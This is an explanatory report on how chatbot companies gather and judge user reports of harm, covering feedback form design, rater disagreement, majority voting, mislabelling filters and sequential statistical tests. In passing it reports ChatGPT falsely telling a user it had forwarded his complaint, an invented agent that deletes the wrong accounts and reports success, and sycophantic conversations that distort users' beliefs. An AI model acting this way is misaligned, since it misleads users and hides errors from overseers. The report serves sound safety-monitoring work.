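Most dislikes have little to do with safety. Hong and colleagues sorted 1,000 disliked conversations by what had gone wrong. The answer was too long or repetitive in 34.3% of them, incomplete in 24.8% and factually wrong in 11.0%. Only 0.9% involved safety or a refusal to help. This certainly underestimates harm, because the researchers had already removed conversations with sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content. The users had also volunteered to share their records. Still, staff who read dislikes in the order they arrive will probably see many complaints about length before one about harm.

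### What ChatGPT's form encouraged

People's own accounts suggest far more reporting than company records do. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Just over half of those said they did so about half the times they used ChatGPT or more. But Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who gave feedback. They advertised on forums for AI enthusiasts and asked about feedback when screening other recruits. They acknowledge that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users, so the survey is a better guide to why people send feedback than to how many do.

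The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how well ChatGPT suited a particular use, or report a technical fault. Social or ethical concern about an answer was the least common of the motives they could choose from. Only 11.2% had heard back from OpenAI, although most of those were satisfied with the response. Another 78 people had used none of the feedback features. Their most common reason, given by 34.6%, was not knowing the features existed.

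Cooper and Zafiroglu then analysed ChatGPT's feedback form, using a framework that sorts a design's effects into what it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses and allows. The form requested feedback under the headings "helpful", "honest" and "harmless". People had to use ChatGPT before they could comment on it. The form encouraged quick votes and comments about performance, and discouraged users from discussing a problem or reporting it as a group. Users couldn't change their feedback after sending it. They could complain elsewhere, but about four in five had not.

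On this view, the form's design is one reason so few comments concern harm. OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT, and ran a competition for them with prizes of $500 in credit for its developer service, but the people surveyed still mostly saw their role as improving performance. The design explanation is plausible, but users may also have met many more wrong answers than harmful ones, and the survey had no other form for comparison. OpenAI has since changed the form. In 2023, a thumbs-down opened a comment box with checkboxes, and by May 2024 it led to a list of feedback categories.

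### Looking for the right button

In a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik and colleagues watched people try to report a problem, which gives better evidence about the design. After inspecting the 40 products, they asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to rate 12 feedback tools on 11 criteria. One criterion was whether the form invited comments about bias, offensive content or other harms.

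The 13 eBay users tried the prototype during video interviews. Each watched a clip of an eBay AI feature and then reported the imaginary problem while thinking aloud.

People who skipped the thumbs buttons because their problem seemed serious looked for a "Report" option in a menu or a link to customer support. Some expected to report the problem to the chatbot itself, and thought this would allow a more detailed exchange. Allan Brooks tried this, and ChatGPT falsely told him it had passed his report on. Yuanbao's users often complain to the chatbot too. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations ended immediately after a poor reply. Staff may never see these complaints unless the company's software picks them out.

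When Frik and colleagues put a flag for serious problems beside the thumbs, some participants couldn't tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs under the answer and putting the flag in a menu, labelled "Report a problem". People who think the thumbs are only for voting would then have another way to report problems, in the menu where several of them looked.

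In some products, even the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were hard to find because they appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Every participant noticed the buttons when they were directly below an answer, but some missed them when the prototype placed them over a picture.

How people reported a problem could also depend on their device. Some products accepted feedback on their website but not in their phone app, and others offered different feedback categories in the two places. Reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than giving other feedback and involved far more reading, some of it about the company's other products.

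### Words for harm

A user who finds the form still has to find the right category. Some forms have no category for harm or bias, and Frik and colleagues saw others that put it below the first level of the menu. Either way, users may conclude that the company only wants to hear about quality.

Adding the missing words only partly solves the problem, because people interpret them differently. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment or bullying. Some weren't sure how "stereotyping or bias" could apply to a shopping tool, and participants who chose that category also chose "offensive or inappropriate". The researchers recommend replacing their three original categories with two, "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful".

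This makes the form easier to use but gives staff less information. A racist answer and a rude one could arrive under the same heading, so they have to read the comment or the conversation to tell them apart. That seems acceptable on a shopping site. But users of a general chatbot may ask about suicide or medicines, so its form probably needs a separate category for danger to a person, with wording tested with its own users.

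Participants also doubted that they could tell whether an answer broke copyright or privacy law. The recommended category begins with "Potential" so that people don't feel they need legal knowledge to choose it. The same doubt could affect reports of bias, since many people in DeVos and colleagues' diary study found it hard to tell whether a bias was really there.

### Privacy and confirmation

Most of the products gave no information about who would read the feedback, what other data the company would collect with it, or what might happen as a result. Some showed a privacy notice only after the user had pressed the thumb button, when the vote had sometimes already been sent. Links to more information often led to long policies about the whole service.

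The eBay users were fairly relaxed about sharing data in their reports. Most expected the company to receive the AI's answer and the exchange that led to it, but only two mentioned other data, such as location or purchase history. One was unhappy to learn that the report would include a record of the session. The researchers also showed participants a version with a switch to leave out the user's identity. Most didn't feel they needed it, a few doubted it would work, and some wanted eBay to know who they were so it could contact them.

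This finding may not apply to chatbots in general. A conversation about shoes reveals much less about a user than one about self-harm, and the participants were reporting an imaginary problem, so they had nothing of their own to hide. Frik and colleagues advise other companies to test an anonymous option with their own users, because preferences may vary with the product and the culture.

Some products gave little or no sign that the report had arrived. In the prototype, the thumb icon changed from an outline to a solid shape, which everyone understood. A brief thank-you message made several people think eBay would take their report seriously. The message also included a link to withdraw the report within six seconds, but many people overlooked it. Several thought such a link would be useful if someone had sent a report in anger.

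The researchers advise companies not to promise a personal reply. This is honest, since few companies could answer every vote, but it doesn't suit someone reporting a serious harm. They therefore suggest that the thank-you message link to customer support, so that the user can take the matter further.

### Detail against effort

Staff need details to check a report, but each extra question makes users more likely to give up. In the invented example, users sent 80 reports, of which 40 had enough detail. Suppose a new compulsory question raises that share from 50% to 75%. If everyone still reports, staff can check 60 reports. If a third of users give up, about 53 reports arrive and staff can check 40, the same as before. The question is therefore worth asking only if fewer than a third of users give up because of it.

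A company can avoid much of this loss by making the questions optional and collecting the technical details itself. The form that Frik and colleagues recommend does both:

| Part of the form | What the user has to do | What it gives staff |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs below the answer, with the label "Share feedback" | Tap once | The answer in question and a verdict on it |
| A heading that names the AI feature | Nothing | Fewer reports about the wrong thing |
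| Six to eight categories, the last of them "Other" | Tap any that apply, or none | The type of problem, which helps them send it to the right team |
| A medium-sized box for "additional comments" | Write something, or leave it empty | What was wrong, in the user's own words |
| The record of the session | Nothing, because the software attaches it | The prompt, the answer and the exchanges before it |
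| A short privacy notice beside the "Submit" button | Read it, or follow a link for more | A sender who can find out where the data will go |

The "Submit" button works from the start, so a user can vote without filling in anything else. Frik and colleagues reason that people who think they must explain themselves may leave without voting. One participant disagreed and suggested that people take the word "optional" to mean "you're off the hook". Several wondered how useful a form would be to eBay if it required nothing, and some thought the categories should be compulsory.

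The researchers are probably right about ordinary complaints, because the session record makes even a vote without a comment useful. When a user reports harm, however, the record may show what the chatbot wrote but not why it hurt the user. Cha gives the example of food recommendations that come to seem reductive, and a member of staff might see nothing wrong with them. The comment box therefore matters more for reports of harm than for complaints about quality. Participants found a box of two or three lines uninviting, and some took "any other feedback" to mean that they should write only about problems missing from the list. The recommended label uses "additional comments" to avoid that misunderstanding.

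The form doesn't ask for a screenshot. Participants liked the idea of adding one, but many said they probably wouldn't bother, and the session record should contain most of what a screenshot would show. The form also lets people choose several categories at once, so an answer that is both false and offensive needs only one report.

Frik and colleagues advise companies to reword or remove categories that people seldom use, but to keep the categories for harm even if people rarely choose them. This is sensible, because a company that kept only popular categories could end up with a form that covers minor complaints, such as long answers, but has no category for harm.

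For serious harm, it would be worth also asking users whether anyone is in danger now and whether they want a reply. These questions would matter most on the "Report a problem" route, where people have already decided that the matter is serious and may put up with a longer form. In the eBay interviews, a few participants assumed that the switch for removing their identity was for requesting a follow-up, which hints at demand for the second question.

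The evidence for the form is encouraging but limited. All the participants were eBay users aged 36 to 70, and the researchers revised the design between interviews and again afterwards. Nobody has measured whether the final version brings in more or better reports than simple thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Two of the paper's four authors work for eBay, which reviewed the manuscript and plans to use a version of the form, although the academic researchers ran the interviews. The largest uncertainty is whether upset or frightened people would behave like people asked to imagine a bad answer about a product.

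### People the form can't help

A reporting form doesn't help people who don't realise anything is wrong. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly incorrect. The signs that Hong and colleagues counted can miss the same people, because repeating a question, complaining and skimming are things people do when they are annoyed. Brooks spent about three weeks absorbed in his conversation, and someone that absorbed may well show none of these signs.

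Software can infer dissatisfaction that users don't express, but not very reliably. Hong and colleagues gave 26 language models a set of conversations and asked whether each user had liked or disliked the answer. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, identified 89.1% of the liked answers but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. A model that the researchers trained on about 17,000 real votes identified 72.4% of the disliked answers. Three customer-service professionals who each judged 50 cases also found the task hard, and were right between 66% and 74% of the time. This is a good reason to keep the feedback button, since users evidently know things about their own reactions that someone reading the transcript can miss.

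It is also a reason not to use such a model to look for harm that users enjoy. The model learns to predict what people will like, and Sharma and colleagues found that people gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs. A more accurate model of users' votes might therefore rate a conversation like Brooks's higher.

Some people recognise the harm later, when the feedback form no longer suits what they need to report. Frik and colleagues found that many products accepted feedback on a single answer but far fewer on a whole conversation. Someone who comes out of a delusion after three weeks would have to choose one message to complain about, and under the rules Cooper and Zafiroglu described, they couldn't take back the approval they had given to earlier ones. Companies could let users report an entire conversation at any time while the record exists. This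 modest change would suit harms that build up slowly much better than adding another category under each answer.

A friend or relative may see the problem before the user does. Only the person in the conversation can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so a worried parent or partner has to find an email address or a web form, as do people who have never used the system.

AI agents make faults even harder for users to notice. Frik and colleagues point out that people who once gave instructions and judged each answer now increasingly watch a system work and have little part in what it does. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a customer database may see only a message that the job is finished. They could give it a thumbs-up and discover a month later that the agent had deleted the wrong accounts.

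## How far crowd judgements of harm can be trusted

When a company receives a report, it has to decide whether the output was harmful. People often disagree about this, so companies commonly ask several raters and take the majority's answer. A majority vote corrects for raters' occasional mistakes, but it can also overrule the few who recognise a harm that the others miss.

### Why raters disagree

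*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023) presents 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. In the United States, 123 people rated the chatbot's last reply in all 350, whereas most rating tasks use three to five raters per conversation. After the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, the other 104 still disagreed a great deal.

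Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used the same ratings to look for reasons. For each rater, their software learned a short set of rules predicting which replies that person would call unsafe. They then compared these rules with ones learned from safety experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but they marked it unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful. Better training and checks on raters' work can reduce both such mistakes and carelessness.

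Other raters had to interpret instructions that didn't clearly cover some replies. Some marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe. A company can settle such cases by rewriting the instructions.

Raters who understand the rules can still disagree about what is harmful. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A company could write a rule for this too, but it would have to choose whose view to adopt. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it is therefore hard to tell whether raters disagree because the rules are unclear or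 because their values differ.

Their analysis counts all 123 raters, apparently including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so carelessness may explain some of the patterns. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated judgements would help to separate the possible causes. A rater who objects every time a chatbot changes the subject is probably following a principle, while one who objects to a reply one day and accepts it the next may just be tired.

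### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but this can be misleading when most outputs are harmless. Suppose two raters each label 90% of outputs safe and 10% harmful at random, without reading them. They will agree on about 82% of outputs, because both choose "safe" 81% of the time and both choose "harmful" 1% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

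kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 88% of outputs, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. *MHSafeEval* (2026) found a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two experts judged 100 counselling dialogues, and their verdicts matched a language model's 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Fleiss's kappa, which Ganguli and colleagues used for Anthropic's red-teaming transcripts, can measure agreement among more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha can too, even when some ratings are missing. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

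The choice of measure can change which group of raters appears to agree most. Aroyo and colleagues found that, among the DICES raters, Latine raters agreed with one another most on a measure that corrects for chance, but White raters agreed most when measured by the share who chose the most popular answer.

A single figure for agreement also doesn't show whether the disagreements matter. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated answers on a five-point scale of harm. They disagreed most often about whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, a distinction that makes little difference to safety. But for one model, Pixtral 12B, they also often disagreed at the severe end of the scale.

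Agreement depends on the kind of harm too. *DisaBench* (2026) tested how chatbots treat disability. When four raters labelled the answers harmful or safe, kappa averaged 0.31 across pairs of raters. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest on pity, where kappa was 0.09. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters generally agreed well. However, they agreed less about answers from GPT-5 and several Claude Sonnet models than about those from the older GPT-4o, perhaps because the newer models' faults were subtler.

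### What a majority vote removes

Raters can agree and all be wrong, so a company also needs to know how often the combined verdict is right. Take an invented example in which five raters judge an output independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 is the number of ways exactly three of the five raters can be right, and the 5 is the number of ways exactly four can be right. The majority vote is therefore right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single rater.

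Suppose an output contains a harm that some people recognise from experience. They make up a fifth of raters, and 90% of them flag the output, compared with 20% of everyone else. A randomly chosen rater flags it 34% of the time (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2). A majority of five randomly chosen raters flags it only about 22% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority is right when each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority flags a harm that mainly one fifth of raters recognise |
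|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 34% |
| 5 | 84% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 13% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Averaging ratings removes random error, but it also removes knowledge that only a minority of raters have, and adding raters strengthens both effects. An average score would at least show that about a third of raters had objected. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes methods that eliminate a minority's view from methods that only weaken it.

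These calculations assume that raters don't influence one another, but the Gemini raters who met to settle their disagreements clearly did, so their final answer may sometimes have been one forceful person's opinion.

A company can also give more weight to reliable raters. If raters' errors are independent and an output is equally likely to be harmful or safe, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). One rater who is right 90% of the time then slightly outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

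The company usually doesn't know how reliable each rater is, but software can estimate it. One common approach starts with the majority's answers and scores each rater by how often they match. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters with high scores, and repeats this until the results stabilise. This works well at reducing the effect of careless ratings. But in the example of the harm that a fifth of raters recognise, those raters would often disagree with the majority, so the software could mark them as unreliable and reduce their influence further. Testing raters on cases with known answers avoids this problem, provided whoever wrote the answers recognises the harm.

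### Who recognises a harm

Real groups are less united than the invented ones. For *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (2024), Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues showed image search results to 2,179 people in the United States. Each person saw three sets that earlier research had identified as biased and a neutral set of flowers or trees. They rated the harm on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings.

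The table gives the share who considered each biased set at least somewhat harmful.

| Participants | Only men as professors or doctors | Only heterosexual couples | Only white babies or CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other participants | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other participants | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
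| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other participants | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

After adjusting for other factors, Kingsley and colleagues found that people of marginalised genders or sexual orientations gave higher harm ratings to all three sets. People who often experienced discrimination, and those with friends or family of marginalised genders or sexual orientations, also gave higher ratings. Ratings from people of marginalised races did not clearly differ from others' for two of the sets and were slightly lower for the couples. The researchers are unsure why.

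The choice of raters greatly affects whether the results for the couples are judged harmful, but no choice produces a consensus. Even people of marginalised sexual orientations were divided. At the rates in the table, if five people were chosen at random from this group, a majority would call the results harmful about 45% of the time, compared with about 13% for five people from outside it.

The effect of knowledge was less clear. People who said they were familiar with algorithms rated the results no differently from others. Kingsley and colleagues conclude that awareness of social bias raises ratings, but for two of the three sets, the largest increase over people who were "not aware at all" was among those who were "not very aware". "Very aware" people showed a smaller increase. The relationship may be complicated, or the labels may be in the wrong order.

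Judging by their explanations, people were often answering different questions. In 47 of 108 sampled comments from people who saw no harm, the writer judged only whether the search engine had worked, for example by returning relevant pictures. In another 31, the writer thought the results were diverse enough, often because they showed people of several races. One participant noticed that there were more heterosexual couples but approved of the racial mix. Clearer instructions might have resolved some of this disagreement.

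The study measured how harmful people considered a bias, so it can't show who was right. Because the published models cover only the biased results, they also don't show whether some groups recognised more bias or gave higher ratings to everything.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more countries, but it records which answers people like rather than which are harmful. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

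The researchers then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. In the US sample, smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that other people rated poorly. Groups of 100 white people tended to choose models with higher average ratings across the whole population than representative groups of 100, but non-white people were worse off with those choices. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

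PRISM's participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so they don't represent the world very well. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people may prefer what is bad for them, such as a chatbot that seems human. Researchers can use preference ratings to see whose views an average leaves out, but the ratings are a poor substitute for judgements of harm.

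### Choosing a remedy

Using more raters reduces the effect of random mistakes and gives a better estimate of how divided people are. But Aroyo and colleagues' large group of raters still differed from the experts. An expert labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with that label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%.

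This is a strong reason to use experts to judge whether an output breaks the company's rules. But the experts belong to the same in-house group that writes the guidelines, so their answers partly reflect the company's existing idea of safety. Raters who object to something the experts accept may have found a gap in the rules.

Matched raters, who have experience of the harm in question, can know things that both the crowd and the experts don't. In the invented example, five raters drawn from the one-fifth who recognise the harm would flag it 99% of the time. But it is hard to know whom to ask before anyone has identified the harm. Kingsley and colleagues' findings on race show that identity is an imperfect guide, and *DisaBench*'s four raters each gave their highest ratings to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. Matching also gives more of the upsetting work to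 the people most affected. Kingsley and colleagues suggest sharing it with others who have experienced discrimination, who understand social bias, or who have come across reports of bias in the media.

Some researchers would keep the whole spread of votes. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected 100 ratings for each prompt and found that safety models predicted people's judgements better when adapted to individuals. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of work on data labelling, describes jury learning, in which software predicts how different people would judge an output and the company chooses which of them sit on an imagined jury. This makes it explicit whose views count, although the jurors' votes are predictions.

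Discarding answers that raters disagree about can lead a company to underestimate harm. In *DisaBench*, 17.5% of answers were harmful when the researchers counted only those on which raters agreed. A fifth rater then judged the disputed answers and called 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%.

When raters disagree about a user report, a sensible compromise is to send the output to an expert or matched rater if any two of five raters flag it. In the invented example, this would catch the harm that only a minority of raters recognise about 55% of the time, instead of 22%. If each rater wrongly flagged 10% of harmless outputs, false alarms would rise from about 1% to 8%. That would be a serious problem if every flag led to a change in the product, but much less so if it led only to a second look.

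When unclear instructions cause disagreement, better definitions may help more than extra votes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three language models judged intent in the same conversations. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed in about 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models, which worked from a detailed written definition. Some of the people flagged alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the definition's tests.

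The paper argues that a model can read the latest definition each time, whereas people need retraining whenever it changes. This is an advantage for enforcing a detailed rule, but greater consistency doesn't prove the models are right, because they may share the same mistakes.

### When raters use AI or stop trying

Contractors paid for their own judgements may submit AI-generated ones instead. OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for doing this, and Cox obtained instructions for the reviewers who check for it. Contractors described warning signs including repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. According to the instructions, reviewers should consider the overall pattern and should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They must also not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

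Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes people once it confirms they used AI to complete a task. Another contractor admitted using AI because they "just needed a little boost" and found no joy in the work. Nobody has published how many ratings AI use affects.

Checks on agreement may not catch contractors who secretly copy their ratings from a language model. For *StereoTales* (2026), people and 23 language models rated the harmfulness of the same 1,580 associations. People's ratings of each association typically varied more (standard deviation 1.00) than the models' ratings did (0.61). The models also avoided the top of the scale. If contractors copied such ratings, they might agree more with one another while giving severe harms lower scores. A company that rewarded agreement could then favour the contractors who cheated.

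One contractor told Cox that they either rated at random or deliberately chose the worst answer, and doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating. One such rater may have little effect on a whole dataset, but matters much more when only five people judge each output. If four are right 70% of the time and the fifth is always wrong, the majority is right only 65% of the time, less often than a single honest rater. If the fifth answers at random, the majority is right 78% of the time. Companies can look for such raters by including cases with obvious answers, although someone who knows which cases are tests can answer those honestly.

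### Users who mislabel on purpose

Anyone can press a feedback button, so companies have less control over users than over contractors. In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States and asked them to rate its messages. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and estimates that about 30% of users held adversarial conversations, for example by trying to trick the chatbot or sending toxic messages.

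Meta asked three crowdworkers to check each of the 2,272 messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. By majority vote, they judged 45.8% of the messages good. Deliberate mislabelling probably explains only part of this, because the figure was 44.0% in ordinary conversations, compared with 50.0% in adversarial ones. Users may have pressed the wrong option or been joking, or they may have recognised a harm the crowdworkers missed. The flags were still informative, since the crowdworkers judged 82.5% of messages without feedback good. The dispute over whether complaints improve a chatbot is therefore partly about how to separate useful complaints from noise.

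Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed filters for this problem. Their approach assumes that someone who gives one false label will probably give others. The most successful filter on simulated data works in three steps:

1. Software divides the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the others and compares the classifier's predictions with the users' labels.
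2. If a user disagrees with the predictions too often, the software removes all of that user's labels.
3. For the remaining users, it removes only the individual labels that disagree with the predictions. A final classifier learns from what is left.

The researchers tested it on simulated users, each with about ten messages. Except in the all-honest case, half of the users gave bad labels.

| Behaviour of the bad half | Classifier's error rate without filtering | Error rate with filtering |
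|---|---|---|
| None, because all users are honest | 4% | 5% |
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 12% |
| Add random errors | 16% | 8% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 10% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 10% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 28% |

The filter works well against simple sabotage and has little downside when everyone is honest. It makes results worse when saboteurs concentrate on subtle harm, because the training data then contains no correctly labelled examples of that harm and the classifier has little to compare the false labels with.

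*BlenderBot 3* (2022) said that Meta planned to use such filters when training the chatbot on users' feedback. Ju and colleagues also tested a related method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, and found that considering a user's other messages helped to identify bad ones. But the test used people's messages to the chatbot rather than their feedback on it, so it gives little evidence on whether the method can detect false feedback.

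The filter could also misclassify honest users with minority views as saboteurs. A user who flags condescending remarks about disability may repeatedly disagree with the classifier because it was trained on labels from people who mostly considered such remarks harmless. Before discarding a user's labels, staff should therefore read some of the labelled messages, preferably with someone who knows the harm that the user describes.

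## When many reports amount to evidence

Raters can decide whether one output was harmful, but one harmful output may have occurred by chance. If a company's monthly reports rise from 100 to 300, its chatbot may have become more dangerous, the chatbot may have three times as many users, or more people may have found the report button. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often that use causes harm.

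Researchers tried to separate changes in reporting, chatbot use and the rate of harm for conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's support about suicide or self-harm. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD's collection of AI news. Removing duplicates and stories about no particular case left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures, they then estimated that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, total harm grew even though the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third.

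That estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. But the example shows that a count is hard to interpret without a figure for how much people use the chatbots.

### A group's share of the reports

Comparing groups of users within one set of reports avoids part of this problem, because a more visible report button should affect every group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this idea into a statistical test, four months before some of them proposed aggregated individual reporting. The test looks for groups that suffer more harm than the average user:

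1. The organisation collecting the reports lists the groups it wants to check. Groups can overlap, so one person may count as a teenager, a woman and a teenage girl.
2. It finds out what share of all users each group makes up.
3. As reports arrive, it works out each group's share of the reports.
4. It tests whether any group's share of the reports is more than beta times its share of the users. Beta is a factor the organisation chooses, such as 1.5.

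A high ratio can have two causes, because the number of reports per user is the number of harms per user multiplied by the number of reports per harm:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is how often the group suffers harm compared with the average user. Relative reporting is how many reports the group sends per harm, again compared with the average. Nobody can read either one off the reports. But if the organisation is willing to assume that relative reporting is at most some number b, and the test shows that the ratio is at least beta, then:

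relative risk ≥ beta ÷ b

In Dai and colleagues' example, no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, and the test finds a group whose share of the reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the users. Members of that group therefore suffer harm at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user.

A second formula gives the share of the group that has suffered harm. It uses two assumed reporting rates, one for harmed members and one for unharmed members, both expressed as multiples of the average user's rate.

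share harmed ≥ (beta − unharmed members' rate) ÷ (harmed members' rate − unharmed members' rate)

Suppose harmed members of a group report at twice the average rate and unharmed members at the average rate. A beta of 1.5 then implies that half the group was harmed, since (1.5 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 0.5. That share would be alarming for any product, but the estimate depends on the two reporting rates, which the company would have to guess or measure separately.

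### Checking after every report

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst looks at the data once, after collecting a preset number of cases. A reporting system has no planned end, and its staff will want to look every time a report arrives, since people may be coming to harm while they wait. Each look is another opportunity for a striking result to appear by chance. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten looks at accumulating data can raise a 5% risk of a false alarm to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

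Dai and colleagues tried two kinds of test that allow constant checking, and the more successful one works like a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares the general method to a gambler playing a game that is fair if nothing is wrong, so large winnings are evidence that something is wrong. The analyst can stop "whenever and for any reason whatsoever" (*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, 2022), and the result is still valid.

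For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets before each report that it will come from that group. The payouts are set so that the gambler breaks even on average if the group's share of the reports is beta times its share of the users, and loses on average if its share of the reports is lower. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the gambler plays. If the organisation runs one game for each of 20 groups, the chance that any of them reaches $200 by luck is at most 20 in 200, or 10%.

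The test records the logarithm of the gambler's money, so that evidence adds up instead of multiplying. If m is the group's share of the users and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1, the evidence changes as follows:

- A report from the group adds ln(1 + λ(1 − beta × m)).
- Any other report adds ln(1 − λ × beta × m), which is negative, so the evidence shrinks.
- The alarm sounds at ln(number of groups ÷ alpha), where alpha is the accepted risk of ever flagging a group wrongly.

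### An invented chatbot case

Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users. The company tests 20 groups, sets beta at 1.5 and alpha at 0.1, and fixes the bet at 1, so it is testing whether teenagers send more than 15% of the reports. Each report from a teenager adds ln(1.85), or 0.615, to a running total, and each other report subtracts 0.163. The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln(200), or 5.3.

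If 40% of the reports come from teenagers, each report adds an average of about 0.148 to the evidence (0.4 × 0.615 − 0.6 × 0.163), so the total reaches 5.3 after about 36 reports on average.

The alarm takes much longer to trigger when the excess is smaller. The table uses the best constant bet for each row, which the company wouldn't know in advance. Dai and colleagues' version therefore adjusts the bet after every report, and would usually need somewhat more reports than the table shows.

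| Teenagers' share of the reports | Compared with their share of users | Average number of reports before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 times | 36 |
| 30% | 3 times | 75 |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 157 |
| 20% | Twice | 586 |

An excess of reports from a small group also takes longer to detect. If a group makes up 1% of users and sends 4% of the reports, its excess is as large as the teenagers' in the first row, but the alarm goes off only after about 410 reports. The invented chatbot that produced 10,000 harmful outputs a month received 80 reports a month, so the company would learn about the teenagers in two weeks and about the smaller group in five months. Testing 200 groups instead of 20 raises the alarm level by 2.3, which adds only about 15 reports in the teenagers' case.

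So far the company has shown only that teenagers send more than their share of reports. If they send twice as many reports per harm as the average user, b is 2 and the bound on their relative risk falls to 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Teenagers could then be suffering less harm than average, despite the alarm.

Dai and colleagues show that it is statistically valid for the company to run the test again on the same reports with a higher beta. With beta at 3, the test would raise the alarm after about 235 reports if teenagers still sent 40% of them. The bound would then be 3 ÷ 2, so teenagers would be suffering at least 1.5 times the average harm, even after allowing for their readiness to report.

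The test can miss excess harm to a group that reports less readily than others. If teenagers sent half the usual number of reports per harm, they could suffer twice the average harm and still send only the expected share of reports. The test also can't detect a fault that harms every group equally.

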